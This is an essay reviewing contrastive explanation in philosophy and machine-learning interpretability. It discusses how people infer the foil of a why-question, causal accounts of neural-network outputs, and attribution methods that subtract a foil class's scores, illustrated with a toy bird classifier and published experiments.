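When someone asked Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that banks were where the money was. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the question was why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a study of how people usually avoid Sutton's mistake.

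They wrote five scenarios with three variations each. In one variation, only Frank wants cooler air, the air outside is hotter than the air inside, and air conditioning would work better than opening a window. Then Sally opens the window and somebody asks why. A group of 51 people judged whether the questioner was asking why Sally opened the window rather than Frank, why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, or why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. Three other groups of about 50 judged the same alternatives without seeing the why-question. The researchers asked the first of these groups what could happen next, before revealing what Sally did. They asked the second which alternative was closest to what happened, and the third what could have happened instead.

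| Judgment | Correlation with the chosen foil | Share of variation it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| what could happen next | 0.58 | 33% |
| what is closest to what happened | 0.62 | 37% |
| what could have happened instead | 0.82 | 67% |

People's choice of foil thus depended most on what seemed possible in hindsight. Learning that Sally opened the window suggests that she wanted cooler air too, which makes air conditioning a more natural alternative. A second analysis, of individual choices, gave the same ranking, and judgments about what could happen next predicted foils worse than random guessing there. The result is less surprising than it seems, however, because "what could have happened instead?" is almost a definition of a foil. Participants also chose from three ready-made options, and they read the questions, so they couldn't use tone of voice.

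Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same material to four language models and sampled each 50 times per question. They compared the models' choices with people's by counting how often their most popular foils matched and by calculating cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between two sets of probabilities (lower is better). Comparing one half of the human participants with the other gave a cross-entropy of 0.86.

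| Model | Same favourite foil as people (of 15) | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 | 1.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 1.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 2.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 2.63 |

The two larger models often picked the same foil as people, but their choices were only loosely related to their own answers about what could have happened instead. Those answers accounted for 37% of the variation in GPT-5.2's foils and 31% in Llama's. Each model had to reply with a single letter, so none could work through the situation first. A model that can do so may perform better. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that chatbot users may need to state the foil themselves.

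Earlier experiments suggest that context affects more than the foil. According to Besch and Gerstenberg, Chin-Parker and Bradner found that changing the background context changes the style of explanation people give, and they argue that people infer the contrast class from the context. A change of style is ambiguous evidence for this, because people might have a different alternative in mind, or they might think a different kind of factor is relevant to the same alternative. Only the first involves a change in the contrast class. Chin-Parker and Cantelon provide more direct evidence for an unstated foil. They asked people to explain why an item belonged to a category, and the explanations implicitly referred to an alternative category. The alternative category also affected how well people learned.

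### Explaining an AI's choice against the user's likely choice

If people don't state a foil, a designer can try to predict it. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Their 628 participants had to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates and explains that many people would choose resistance training, which is better for muscle but does less for flexibility.

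The researchers trained a second model on other people's unaided choices and used it to produce the foil. Each exercise's score was a weighted sum of a few features, such as intensity and goals, so subtracting one exercise's weighted features from the other's showed where they differed. GPT-4 then described those differences in prose. The researchers simulated the AI and set it to give the right answer about 71% of the time.

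Participants did five exercises alone, then fourteen with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The last five measured learning, adjusted for performance on the first five.

| Help during the middle tasks | Correct with help | Correct alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| contrast with a predicted foil | 56% | 47% |
| contrast with the user's own answer | 57% | 43% |
| contrast with a random foil | 54% | 41% |
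| reasons for the AI's choice only | 58% | 39% |
| no AI | 31% | 32% |

People who saw a predicted foil learned significantly more than people who saw only the reasons for the AI's choice (an effect of 0.35 standard deviations), and they were about as accurate while they had help. They also felt more in control of their decisions. But the contrast did not make them more sceptical of the AI. When it was wrong, people in every group that had AI help followed it between 54% and 59% of the time. The learning benefit was larger for people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking, who got 52% correct compared with 42% for low scorers.

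For pragmatists, the most important comparison is between a foil the user probably had in mind and a random one. That difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), perhaps because even a random exercise was a fairly sensible alternative. Using participants' own answers as the foil didn't help more than predicting them, but participants in that group saw an ordinary explanation whenever they agreed with the AI, and they felt less competent. So Buçinca and colleagues have good evidence that people learn more from a contrast with a predicted foil than from a plain list of reasons, and weaker evidence that the foil has to be the asker's own. They measured learning immediately afterwards, on a single task. Their explanations also concerned why pilates suits Natalie, not why a network with millions of parameters would have selected it.

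### Whether this is all about which question is asked

A contrastivist can reply that these cases concern which question the asker has in mind, and that once the question is clear, the correct answer doesn't depend on the asker. This reply is enough for the studies of foils. Besch and Gerstenberg's participants had to guess the foil because the question was incomplete, and they wouldn't have had to if the asker had named it. Similarly, the answer to whether pilates improves flexibility more than resistance training does is the same for every reader, however much they learn from the comparison.

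In the burning house example, we need to distinguish true answers from useful ones. "Thatch rather than tiles" and "drought rather than rain" both made the difference between a fire and no fire, so for either version of Bob, both pass Schaffer's test of what would have happened under the stated alternatives. Harding and colleagues can agree, because in their account whether a "because" claim is true depends only on what caused what, and the listener's decision affects only which truth is worth telling him. A method that scores every feature avoids choosing among true answers, or at least leaves the choice to the reader.

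The conductor example is harder for the contrastivist. Van Fraassen could accept the reply, because he counts the relevance relation as part of the question, but he would deny that stating the foil is enough to state the question. The technician and the physicist both want to know why the conductor warped rather than keeping its shape, so the foil can't account for the difference between them. Pincock's proposal would require them to differ in the type of contrast, but their contrasts are identical.

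One way to represent the difference is to add an alternative to the cause. The technician has in mind a closed switch rather than an open one, and the physicist has in mind a strong field rather than a weak one. The same method applies to Hanson's accident, with a careful driver or a sound brake as the alternative. But anyone who can name the alternative to the cause has nearly answered her own question. For example, "Did the driver's negligence rather than care cause death rather than survival?" needs only a yes or a no.

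It is more natural to restrict the candidates, by asking which of the driver's actions, or which events in the last hour, made the difference. This restriction is easy to state and applies in the same way whoever is asking. But because it isn't one of the alternatives being contrasted, a contrastivist who accepts it has to give up the idea that the alternatives alone make a question complete. They can still say that a complete question has an answer independent of the asker.

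A restriction to causes would also exclude the visitor's question about the purpose of the warping, unless somebody had designed the conductor to warp. That exclusion may matter little for classifiers, since most people who ask about them presumably want to know about causes of some kind. The birdwatcher and the developer both do, and they also share the contrast "crow rather than magpie". Changing the foil would not turn a question about the bird into a question about the training examples.

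## Whether a network's output has causes in the required sense

In Schaffer's test, we ask what would have happened if somebody had set a railway switch differently. If we use this test on a neural network, we assume that the features of an input cause the output, roughly as the switch setting caused the train to arrive. One can doubt this, because a trained network is also a mathematical function, and nothing causes 2 + 2 to be 4.

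### Changing one input at a time

The philosopher Sam Baron thinks that a network's inputs cause its outputs. He uses Woodward's definition, on which X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y (or the probabilities of its values) while every other variable in the set stays fixed. Neural networks suit this definition better than most things do, because a researcher can change one number in the input, keep the rest the same and run the network again, which is impossible with an event such as a famine.

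Baron also includes the foil in his definition of causal understanding, which is correctly identifying the input variables that caused the model to give one output rather than another on a particular run. Someone who identifies only some of the causes has partial understanding. An explanation that feels satisfying but leaves a person with only false beliefs about the causes provides no understanding.

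The toy bird classifier has only four possible inputs, so one can check all of them.

| Wings | White patch | Logits (crow, magpie, emu) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | no (the actual bird) | 4, 3, 0 | crow |
| large | yes | 2, 5, 0 | magpie |
| small | no | 1, 0, 2 | emu |
| small | yes | −1, 2, 2 | tie between magpie and emu |

The table supports the earlier results of Schaffer's test. The lack of a patch caused "crow" rather than "magpie". Large wings caused "crow" rather than "emu", but not "crow" rather than "magpie", because they add 3 to both the crow and magpie logits.

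One can also apply the test to the logits instead of the winning class. The logit for "crow" is 4 higher than the logit for "emu", and a patch would have cut that difference to 2. So the lack of a patch did not cause the network to output "crow" rather than "emu", but it did cause a difference of 4 rather than 2. Feature attribution divides up differences like this one, so a feature can receive a score without having decided the class.

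### What a list of nearest alternatives leaves out

Many tools explain a decision by searching for a small change to the input that would have reversed it, an approach that Sandra Wachter and colleagues pioneered. In Baron's example, a bank's model rejects Sara's loan application. The tool reports that a higher income, more savings or a greater age would each have led to approval if everything else had stayed the same. Each item describes an intervention that would have changed the output, so it passes Woodward's test, and Sara learns some causes of her rejection.

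She may not learn all of the causes. Suppose that a slight change to one feature would reverse a decision, and so would a larger change to another. A tool that looks only for the nearest alternative will report the first feature and omit the second, though both are causes. Baron imagines a bank that exploits this by choosing a measure of distance on which changing an applicant's race always counts as a bigger change than altering income or savings. If race caused the bank to reject another applicant, Alex, he would never see it on his list. Some tools leave out such attributes because applicants can't change them, which is a more defensible reason.

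Baron's remedy is to give people a complete list of the causes and a shorter list of changes they could realistically make. Sara might want both. Perhaps the bank would have approved her loan only if she had paid off her entire debt of 200,000. The debt is then a cause under Woodward's definition, because some intervention on it would have changed the bank's decision, but telling her to clear it is not practical advice.

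Schaffer's test is more specific than Woodward's definition here. Owing 200,000 rather than nothing caused rejection rather than approval, but owing 200,000 rather than 150,000 did not. Baron's complete list would simply include "debt", because he specifies the alternative output but not the alternative input.

Often no single change reverses the output, and a tool has to alter twenty or more features together. Baron then treats the group as one variable and its members as parts of a cause. Taken literally, this counts irrelevant features as parts of causes. In the bird classifier, the patch alone makes the difference between "crow" and "magpie", so wings and patch together do too, and the wings would count as part of the cause even though they contribute nothing. Requiring that no smaller group would have been enough to reverse the output excludes the wings.

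A complete list also requires a lot of computation. Twenty features form more than a million groups, each with many possible values, and Baron acknowledges that someone would still have to show the calculation is practical.

### A function or a machine

In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman argues that networks are not the kind of thing that can contain causes. A network is a function fitted to data by a training procedure, and software is an abstract specification that many machines can carry out. The chips do contain causal processes, but he thinks that people who want an explanation of a network are asking about the function. This objection is somewhat harder for Baron to answer because he accepts that counterfactuals can be true in mathematics without being causal, such as a claim about what factors 13 would have if it weren't prime.

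Buijsman still thinks why-questions about networks have answers, because outputs depend counterfactually on inputs and this dependence can play the role that causation plays in other explanations. He finds that a change to a network's input meets all of Woodward's conditions for an intervention except the requirement that the relations involved be causal. These counterfactuals are also easier to evaluate than the one about 13, which requires imagining something impossible. A network's function has a value for every possible input, so we can find out what the output would have been by running the network once more on the changed input.

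The direction of explanation is a harder problem. Explanations should go from input to output, but a tool that finds the nearest input for a desired output seems to support reverse counterfactuals, such as "had the output been 'magpie', the bird would have had a patch". Buijsman solves this by appealing to the computers that run the network. Any such computer needs the input before it can compute the output, and causal links connect its steps.

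This solution allows much of what Baron needs. A particular run, in which somebody loads a photograph and a word appears on a screen, is an event with causes in the ordinary sense. The run's output differs from the function's only when something goes wrong. If a faulty memory chip alters a logit, for example, the fault is a cause of the word on the screen but has nothing to do with the function. If the machine works properly, the run with a patch would have produced whatever output the function gives with that patch. Anyone who dislikes the word "cause" can accept every verdict about the bird and call it a fact about dependence.

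Some questions about networks don't have answers of this form, though. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, except in special cases, a risk score cannot meet three common standards of fairness at once. Buijsman uses the theorem to explain why a model that is fair by one standard is unfair by another, without appealing to any alternative input.

### A second case to compare

Lipton's difference condition needs a second case for comparison, such as Jones, who didn't develop paresis when Smith did. A single run of a network doesn't include a second case, so an alternative input has to supply one.

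Miller shows how to do this with a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations that specify how each depends on others. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) restates his definition, in which a contrastive cause is a pair of values for the same variables, X = x and X = x′, that accounts for another pair, the fact and the foil.

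In Miller's bifactual contrasts, the foil also happened, but in another case. Someone who asks why the network labelled one photograph "crow" and another "magpie" can compare two actual runs, just as Lipton compared two patients. In a counterfactual contrast, the foil never happened. Miller therefore uses an altered model in place of Jones. An intervention has made the foil occur in that model, and x′ must be part of a cause of the foil there.

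For the actual bird, the output "crow" requires both large wings and the lack of a patch. Setting P to 1 changes the output to "magpie" while the wings stay large. The contrastive cause leaves out the wings because they have the same value in both cases, so it is "no patch" paired with "patch". Under Miller's definition, a contrastive cause only has to include the parts of the full causes that are relevant to both fact and foil, and a further condition ensures that none of those parts are left out unnecessarily.

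For Miller, the model and the actual circumstances determine whether a pair of values is a contrastive cause, but whether it is also an explanation depends on what the asker knows. This is because he extends a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl on which an explanation must tell its recipient something new. A birdwatcher who has noticed that there is no patch, and knows nothing else about the classifier, may need a different explanation from one who hasn't seen the bird. This partly satisfies pragmatists without making causes depend on who is asking.

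### One contrast or a general rule

In earlier work, Buijsman agreed that explanations contrast causes as well as effects, but argued that a single contrast isn't enough. Suppose a baseball has broken a window. The fact that a slower ball would have left the glass intact seems to explain this. It is also true that the window would have survived if the Earth had been much more massive, because stronger gravity would have brought the ball down before it reached the window, but this doesn't seem to explain the break. Buijsman thinks the remark about speed explains only because it suggests the rule that glass breaks when something hits it fast enough. He therefore requires a generalization that matches the model's output, within a chosen margin, for the actual input and for at least one other input with a different output.

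Networks provide many contrasts that suggest no sensible rule. One of Buijsman's examples is a classifier that labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but got the same picture right when the shovel was red or blue. "Yellow rather than red caused 'banana' rather than 'dragonfly'" passes Schaffer's test, but it doesn't show whether the classifier generally treats yellow things as bananas, which someone would need to know to predict its next mistake.

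He also cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues on advice about insulin doses. People who saw two counterfactual examples for each decision did no better than people who saw no explanation. Rules helped people identify which factor had mattered but did not help them predict what the system would do next, perhaps because each rule covered only one decision. These results modestly support rules over bare contrasts.

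Baron can accept all of this, since he takes only the definition of a cause from Woodward, who thinks an explanation also needs a generalization. But that requirement limits what stating the alternatives can achieve. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. The rules "it pecks at scarlet things" and "it pecks at red things" both give the right result for the scarlet card and for a blue one. Buijsman prefers the rule about red because it also gives the right result for a crimson card. That preference is sensible, but it doesn't come from the contrast between scarlet and blue. So "scarlet rather than blue" is enough to give the cause, but choosing a rule takes a further standard.

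### Scores that only measure associations

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, doubt that most attribution scores are causal. They define a causal effect as how the prediction would change if somebody intervened on a feature from outside. They think most methods, including all those based on gradients (the slopes of the output with respect to each feature), only measure associations relative to a reference distribution, a weighted set of input references. The scores become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and researchers rarely state those assumptions.

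Whether this is fair depends on how a method fills in the features it leaves out. In the bird classifier, crow's lead over magpie is 1 − 4P, so wings have no effect on it. Suppose half the birds in a reference collection have large wings, and 75% of the large-winged birds have a patch but only 25% of the others do. Crow's lead then averages −1 over the whole collection and −2 over the large-winged birds. A conditional method compares these averages and attributes a drop of 1 in crow's lead to large wings, even though wings don't affect that lead. An interventional method gives every bird large wings and leaves the patches as they were, so the average stays at −1 and wings get no credit. Shapley values, a popular way of dividing credit among features, can use either calculation.

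The charge of mere association is right about the conditional score, but it is too broad if it also covers the interventional score, which Sarpong and Commey themselves describe as corresponding to a hard intervention. Even a gradient is causal in Woodward's sense, as long as the claim is about the network, because it is the rate at which the output would respond to a small change in one input. Neither gradients nor interventional scores show what would happen to a bird's markings if its wings grew larger.

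### Causes in the model and causes in the world

A flagpole's height determines the length of its shadow. A program that calculates the height from the shadow's length and the angle of the sun reverses this causal order, because the shadow's length is an input that determines the program's output. Buijsman uses this example to make clear that an explanation of a model is about what the model does with its inputs, whatever produced them.

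The two orders are easy to confuse when features affect one another. If somebody asks whether high expenses caused a bank's network to rate an applicant as high-risk, one can change the entry for expenses and leave the rest of the form alone, or imagine the applicant spending less and let the consequences change other entries too. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) accounts for these consequences by connecting the network to a separate structural causal model of its inputs.

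They use Halpern's 2015 definition, under which a set of features is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions. First, the features and the outcome both occurred. Second, changing those features would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other features held at their actual values. Third, no smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The applicant in their example has a high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, no unsecured exposure (a risk to the bank) and no guarantor. The network gives a risk score of 0.66, and the bank treats any score of at least 0.5 as high risk. With low expenses the score would have been 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. In the causal model, removing the negative cashflow would have created unsecured exposure, and the rating would have remained high. The rating would have become low only if the exposure had stayed as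 it was. The odd link between better cashflow and new exposure results from the background conditions that the researchers chose for the example.

The claim "negative rather than non-negative cashflow caused a high rather than a low rating" passes Schaffer's test if only that entry on the form changes, but fails it if the applicant's other circumstances are allowed to adjust. The fact, the foil and both values of cashflow are the same in each case. To get a definite answer, we have to state the complete alternative input, or at least what happens to the other features. Strobel and colleagues count cashflow as a cause because their definition permits holding the exposure fixed, and they report that condition with the cause.

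In one study's artificial test cases, a method that treated features as independent found only 33% of the true minimal causes. Of the causes it reported, 74.3% were enough to change the outcome but included more features than necessary. For instance, if lowering someone's expenses would also improve their cashflow, changing expenses alone may be enough to change the outcome, but a method that ignores this connection may have to change both.

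The researchers also trained a network on data from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. The network flags households whose benefits should be reviewed for possible errors, and the researchers based their causal model on the programme's regulations. Using this model, they found a median of 23 causes per flagged household. When they treated the features as independent, the median rose to 50, and 14.9% of the causes on these longer lists were spurious under the causal model. The test covered only 11 cases, and the judgement that a cause is spurious depends on the causal model, which the researchers assume is accurate. Somebody who only wants to know how the network responds to its inputs doesn't need that model.

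Their method found every minimal cause for models with up to 28 yes-or-no features in under three minutes per case. The complete list Baron wants may therefore be feasible for a loan application, but perhaps not for a photograph, which has thousands of pixels. In 18.3% of the completed test runs, the output had no causes under this definition, because no permitted change to the features moved the network's score by more than 0.3, the smallest difference the researchers counted as another outcome.

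Using yes-or-no features also means that Strobel and colleagues don't have to choose a comparison, because the only alternative to high expenses is low expenses. They acknowledge that with continuous features, somebody would have to specify which interventions to allow.

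## Fixing the output alternative

A network's possible outputs form a fixed list, so naming an output alternative is easier than choosing among all the ways to change an input. Once the asker has picked a foil, most contrastive methods divide the logit difference (the fact's logit minus the foil's) among the input's features. Researchers who patch activations inside a network often measure this difference too.

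### Subtracting the foil's scores

Gradient times input is one of the simplest of these methods. It multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the output with respect to that feature. The slope of a difference is the difference between the slopes, so for feature $x_i$

$$x_i\frac{\partial (z_{\text{fact}}-z_{\text{foil}})}{\partial x_i} = x_i\frac{\partial z_{\text{fact}}}{\partial x_i} - x_i\frac{\partial z_{\text{foil}}}{\partial x_i}.$$

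The contrastive score is the fact's score minus the foil's score. Someone who has calculated ordinary scores for every class can answer any "why this class rather than that one?" question by subtraction.

The bird classifier's logits are weighted sums, so gradient times input gives the same scores as comparing the input with an all-zero reference, a bird with small wings and no patch. The scores for the actual bird (W = 1, P = 0) are as follows.

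| Quantity explained | Score for W | Score for P |
|---|---|---|
| crow's logit | 3 | 0 |
| magpie's logit | 3 | 0 |
| emu's logit | −2 | 0 |
| crow minus magpie | 0 | 0 |
| crow minus emu | 5 | 0 |

Large wings raise crow's logit by 3, so they score 3 if the question is only "why crow?" They score 0 when the alternative is magpie, because they raise magpie's logit by the same amount, and 5 when the alternative is emu, because they lower emu's logit by 2.

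The zeros for crow minus magpie look wrong, since the lack of a patch caused "crow" rather than "magpie" under Schaffer's test. But the reference bird has no patch either, so comparing against it can't show the missing patch's effect. Naming the foil makes the question more precise but doesn't supply the alternative input needed to answer it.

Swapping one foil for another changes each feature's score by the difference between the two foils' own scores, because the fact's scores cancel in the subtraction. Going from magpie to emu changes the score for wings by 3 − (−2) = 5. If two foils respond to the input in the same way, it makes no difference which one the asker names.

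For two of Yin and Neubig's three methods, gradient times input and erasure (replacing a token with zeros), the contrastive score is the difference between the two classes' scores. This doesn't hold for the third, gradient norm, which adds up the absolute values of the slopes. A patch that lowers crow's logit by 2 and raises magpie's by 2 has a gradient norm of 2 for both classes, so subtracting one from the other gives 0. Yin and Neubig instead subtract the logits first and then take the norm, which gives the patch a score of 4. This is closer to Schaffer's verdict, but a norm has no sign, so the reader can't tell from it which of the two classes a patch favours.

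Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, argue that scores for a single logit can't explain a classification. Suppose somebody changes the bird classifier so that large wings add 10 more to every logit. The probabilities stay the same for every bird, but the score of wings for "crow" rises from 3 to 13. The scores for crow minus magpie and crow minus emu don't change. This is a strong argument if the asker wants to know why the network chose one class over others. Somebody who wants to know why crow's logit is 4 can still use the single-logit scores, because the change also raises that logit to 14.

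### The foil inside a probability

Some people explain the fact's probability instead of its logit, and this introduces foils that they haven't chosen. The logarithm of the fact's probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum in the softmax formula. The slope of that second term is the average of all the classes' slopes, weighted by their probabilities. Since the probabilities add up to 1,

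$$\nabla \log p_{\text{fact}} = \nabla z_{\text{fact}} - \sum_s p_s \nabla z_s = \sum_s p_s\,(\nabla z_{\text{fact}} - \nabla z_s).$$

Here ∇ is the list of slopes with respect to the features, and s runs over all the classes. The term for the fact is zero. Each remaining term is a contrast between the fact and one other class, weighted by that class's probability.

The bird classifier gives crow a probability of about 0.72, magpie 0.27 and emu 0.01. So an explanation of crow's probability with no named foil is mostly a contrast with magpie, which has about 95% of the weight on foils. But that contrast doesn't necessarily account for most of each feature's slope. The slope for the patch is about −1.09, nearly all from the contrast with magpie. The slope for wings is only 0.07, all from the contrast with emu, because wings don't separate crows from magpies.

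Wang and Wang recommend this implicit foil and call it the weighted contrast. They rescale the weights on the other classes to add up to 1, and show that, for many explanation methods, explaining the weighted contrast gives a result proportional to explaining the probability. A programmer can therefore get a weighted contrast from existing software by explaining the probability instead of the logit. Wang and Wang compare it with two older foils, the strongest rival class alone and the plain average of all rival classes. The slopes for the bird classifier are as follows.

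| Alternative to crow | Slope for W | Slope for P |
|---|---|---|
| none (crow's logit alone) | 3 | −2 |
| strongest rival (magpie) | 0 | −4 |
| plain average of magpie and emu | 2.5 | −3 |
| average weighted by probability | 0.24 | −3.91 |

The plain average gives emu as much influence as magpie, although emu has a probability of only about 1%. It also gives each rival very little weight in a classifier with hundreds of classes. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated much of Wang and Wang's work and found that explanations using the plain average looked almost the same as those with no foil.

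The weighted contrast depends on the network's probabilities, so the implicit foil changes from one input to the next. For a bird with small wings and no patch, the network outputs "emu", and about 73% of the weight on foils goes to crow and 27% to magpie. Someone who wonders why the network didn't output "magpie" would get an explanation mainly about crows, and she couldn't tell this from the scores.

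Wang and Wang point out that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients for explaining the probability, but popular tools apply it to the logit because programmers usually build models without the final softmax step. Two people could run integrated gradients on the same photograph, with the same reference and no named foil, and get different scores because only one program included the softmax. They would be explaining different quantities without knowing it. This problem is smaller in a classifier with two classes, because there is only one possible foil and the slopes of the probability are proportional to those of the logit difference.

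### Heatmaps for similar classes

Image researchers began subtracting foils because heatmaps often looked the same for every class. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes an output's score back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed to it. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) applied LRP to a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. The heatmaps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each highlighted both animals. A contrastive version of the "zebra" heatmap highlighted only the zebra. The contrastive heatmaps always differed between classes, but for some classes they didn't make sense to a human reader.

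In Wang and Wang's main example, the network gave a photograph of a black-footed albatross a 73% probability of being a northern fulmar, a similar species, and 22% of being an albatross. They used GradCAM, which makes heatmaps from the activations of a late layer, to find the areas that counted against "albatross", then blurred them. If the heatmap had picked out what separates the two species, the albatross probability should have risen, but it fell below 5%. When they repeated the test with the weighted contrast, the probability rose to 84%.

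Eriksson and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on a network that classifies photographs of 200 bird species. They used only images in which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%, and compared only the top two species. They then kept either the areas that a GradCAM heatmap marked as favouring a species or the areas it marked as counting against it, and blurred the rest of the image. The table shows how that species' average share of the pair's combined probability changed.

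| Species and areas kept | Before | Plain GradCAM | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| most likely, areas in favour | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| most likely, areas against | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| second most likely, areas in favour | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| second most likely, areas against | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

In the last row, keeping only the areas that plain GradCAM counted against the second species raised that species' share, whereas keeping only those that the weighted contrast counted against it lowered its share, as it should have. The pattern was similar when the researchers filled the other areas with zeros or average values instead of blurring them.

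Another experiment, on nine networks and a standard set of photographs, changed each pixel very slightly in the direction that an explanation indicated. Changes based on the weighted contrast, or on a contrast with the strongest rival, raised the correct class's probability and the network's accuracy. Changes based on the plain explanation or the plain average raised the correct class's logit instead. These results were almost mathematically certain, because following the slope of a quantity normally increases it. The blurring test also favours the weighted contrast to some extent, because it scores a method by probabilities and the weighted contrast explains a probability. Both experiments are good evidence for one of Wang and Wang's main claims, that the two kinds of explanation concern different quantities, but weaker evidence that the contrastive kind is more faithful to the network.

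Eriksson and colleagues got numbers similar to the original's, but their heatmaps had much larger negative areas. They also found an error in one of the published equations, and learned from Wang and Wang that the original experiment had used nudges three times as large as reported.

### Words that a language model could have written

The case for naming a foil is strongest for language models, because a single token determines several features at once, such as part of speech, number, gender and meaning. Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive scores can separate these features. They used BLiMP, a collection of paired sentences that differ slightly, with only one grammatical sentence in each pair. In "Katherine can't help herself", "Katherine" is the reason for "herself" rather than "himself", so a good explanation of that contrast should rank "Katherine" highly.

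One of their measures averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant word. The score is 1 if that word always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. The table gives the results of gradient times input for two kinds of sentence.

| Contrast | Model | Random ranking | No foil | With foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "herself" rather than "himself" | GPT-2 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| "herself" rather than "himself" | GPT-Neo | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
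| "this mouse" rather than "this mice" | GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| "this mouse" rather than "this mice" | GPT-Neo | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Contrastive scores did better overall across the three methods and all the sentence types, but the table shows that naming the foil can make the ranking worse. GPT-2's near-perfect 0.98 without a foil is less impressive than it looks because scores with no foil favour the token just before the prediction, as in the "barking" example, and in "this mouse" that token is the relevant one. Yin and Neubig found that the benefit of a foil usually grew with the distance between the relevant word and the prediction. The test also assumes that the model relies on the word a grammarian would point to, so a low score could mean the model uses other evidence.

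They then asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, and collected 4,000 answers. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation. Gradient times input raised this to 64.0% without a foil and 65.6% with one, and erasure raised it to 63.1% and 64.6%. The benefit of the foil was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05). The students also rated explanations with a foil as useful more often, particularly for erasure, where the share rose from 47% to 65%. The students saw both words with every explanation, so they always knew the foil, and the study tests only whether the scores should take account of it.

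Translation shows more clearly what a foil adds. A model translating "You cannot bring your dog here" into French chose "votre", the polite word for "your". With no foil, only the English words had high scores, and these don't explain the politeness. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model chose "votre" rather than the familiar "ton", the polite forms it had already written, "Vous" and "pouvez", also had high scores.

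### Labels for sentences and biographies

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, apply the contrast inside the network. A text classifier turns its input into a list of numbers, h, and its final layer multiplies h by a list of weights for each class to get the logits. Let u be the fact's weights minus the foil's. The logit difference is then the product $u^\top h$. Jacovi and colleagues keep only the part of h that lies in the direction of u:

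$$C(h) = \frac{u u^\top}{u^\top u}\,h.$$

Projecting h discards everything in it that supports the fact and the foil equally. The method then removes something from the input, or from h, and measures how much the fact's share of the combined probability of fact and foil changes. That share depends only on the logit difference, which the projection doesn't change. So for this measure, projecting h is another way of explaining the logit difference.

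One of their classifiers reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Earlier research found that such classifiers often choose "implies" simply because the sentences share words. Jacovi and colleagues removed the information about shared words from h. The fact's share fell by 0.433 when the fact was "implies" and the foil was "neutral", but only by 0.006 when the foil was "contradicts". Shared words therefore help explain why the classifier chose "implies" rather than "neutral", but hardly explain why it didn't choose "contradicts".

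Another classifier reads a short biography and picks one of 27 professions. When the researchers hid names and pronouns, the share for "paralegal" fell by an average of 10.5 percentage points against "attorney", but by only 0.02 points against "composer". About 91% of the paralegals in the data are women, compared with 38% of the attorneys, so the classifier seems to use gender to tell these two similar jobs apart. Most effects were much smaller. For "physician", the largest was 0.6 points, against "professor". Against "nurse" it was −0.3 points, so names and pronouns counted slightly in favour of "nurse".

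Jacovi and colleagues also looked for the word or pair of words that mattered most to some mistaken outputs, both with and without a foil. In the examples they show, the words found without a foil usually matched those found with one, most often when the foil was the correct label. They suggest that an explanation without a foil may have an implicit one. The softmax formula gives a reason to expect this for explanations of probability, since the correct label will often be the most probable alternative to a mistaken output. But we can't tell from a few examples how common this is.

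Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, cast doubt on the benefits of naming a foil. They tested three kinds of language model, each in three sizes, on four text-classification datasets, and explained the outputs with LRP, gradient times input and gradient norm. They also asked people to mark the words that justified the labels of 100 biographies, sometimes with a foil and sometimes without. Explanations with and without a foil agreed closely for both models and people, and the models' explanations matched people's choices equally well with or without one. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily explain things contrastively.

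The result may only mean that people already had a foil in mind when nobody named one. Or the words that mark someone as a nurse may distinguish nurses from physicians and from most other professions, so the foil would have little effect on which words people choose. Either way, the result doesn't conflict with the paralegal result, which concerned names and pronouns rather than the most important words and was much larger than most of the others. Classifying biographies is also easier than predicting the next word, because a biography often contains a few words that point to one profession, whereas the word "from" before "barking" supports thousands of verbs equally.

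### Finding a foil for a real mistake

Most of these experiments started with a foil already available. BLiMP provides the ungrammatical word, and a classifier provides a list of labels. Someone who gets a wrong answer from a language model usually knows only that the answer is wrong, and would have to choose a particular token to represent a correct one. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried to do this for failures of small open models on four standard benchmarks, mostly using a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

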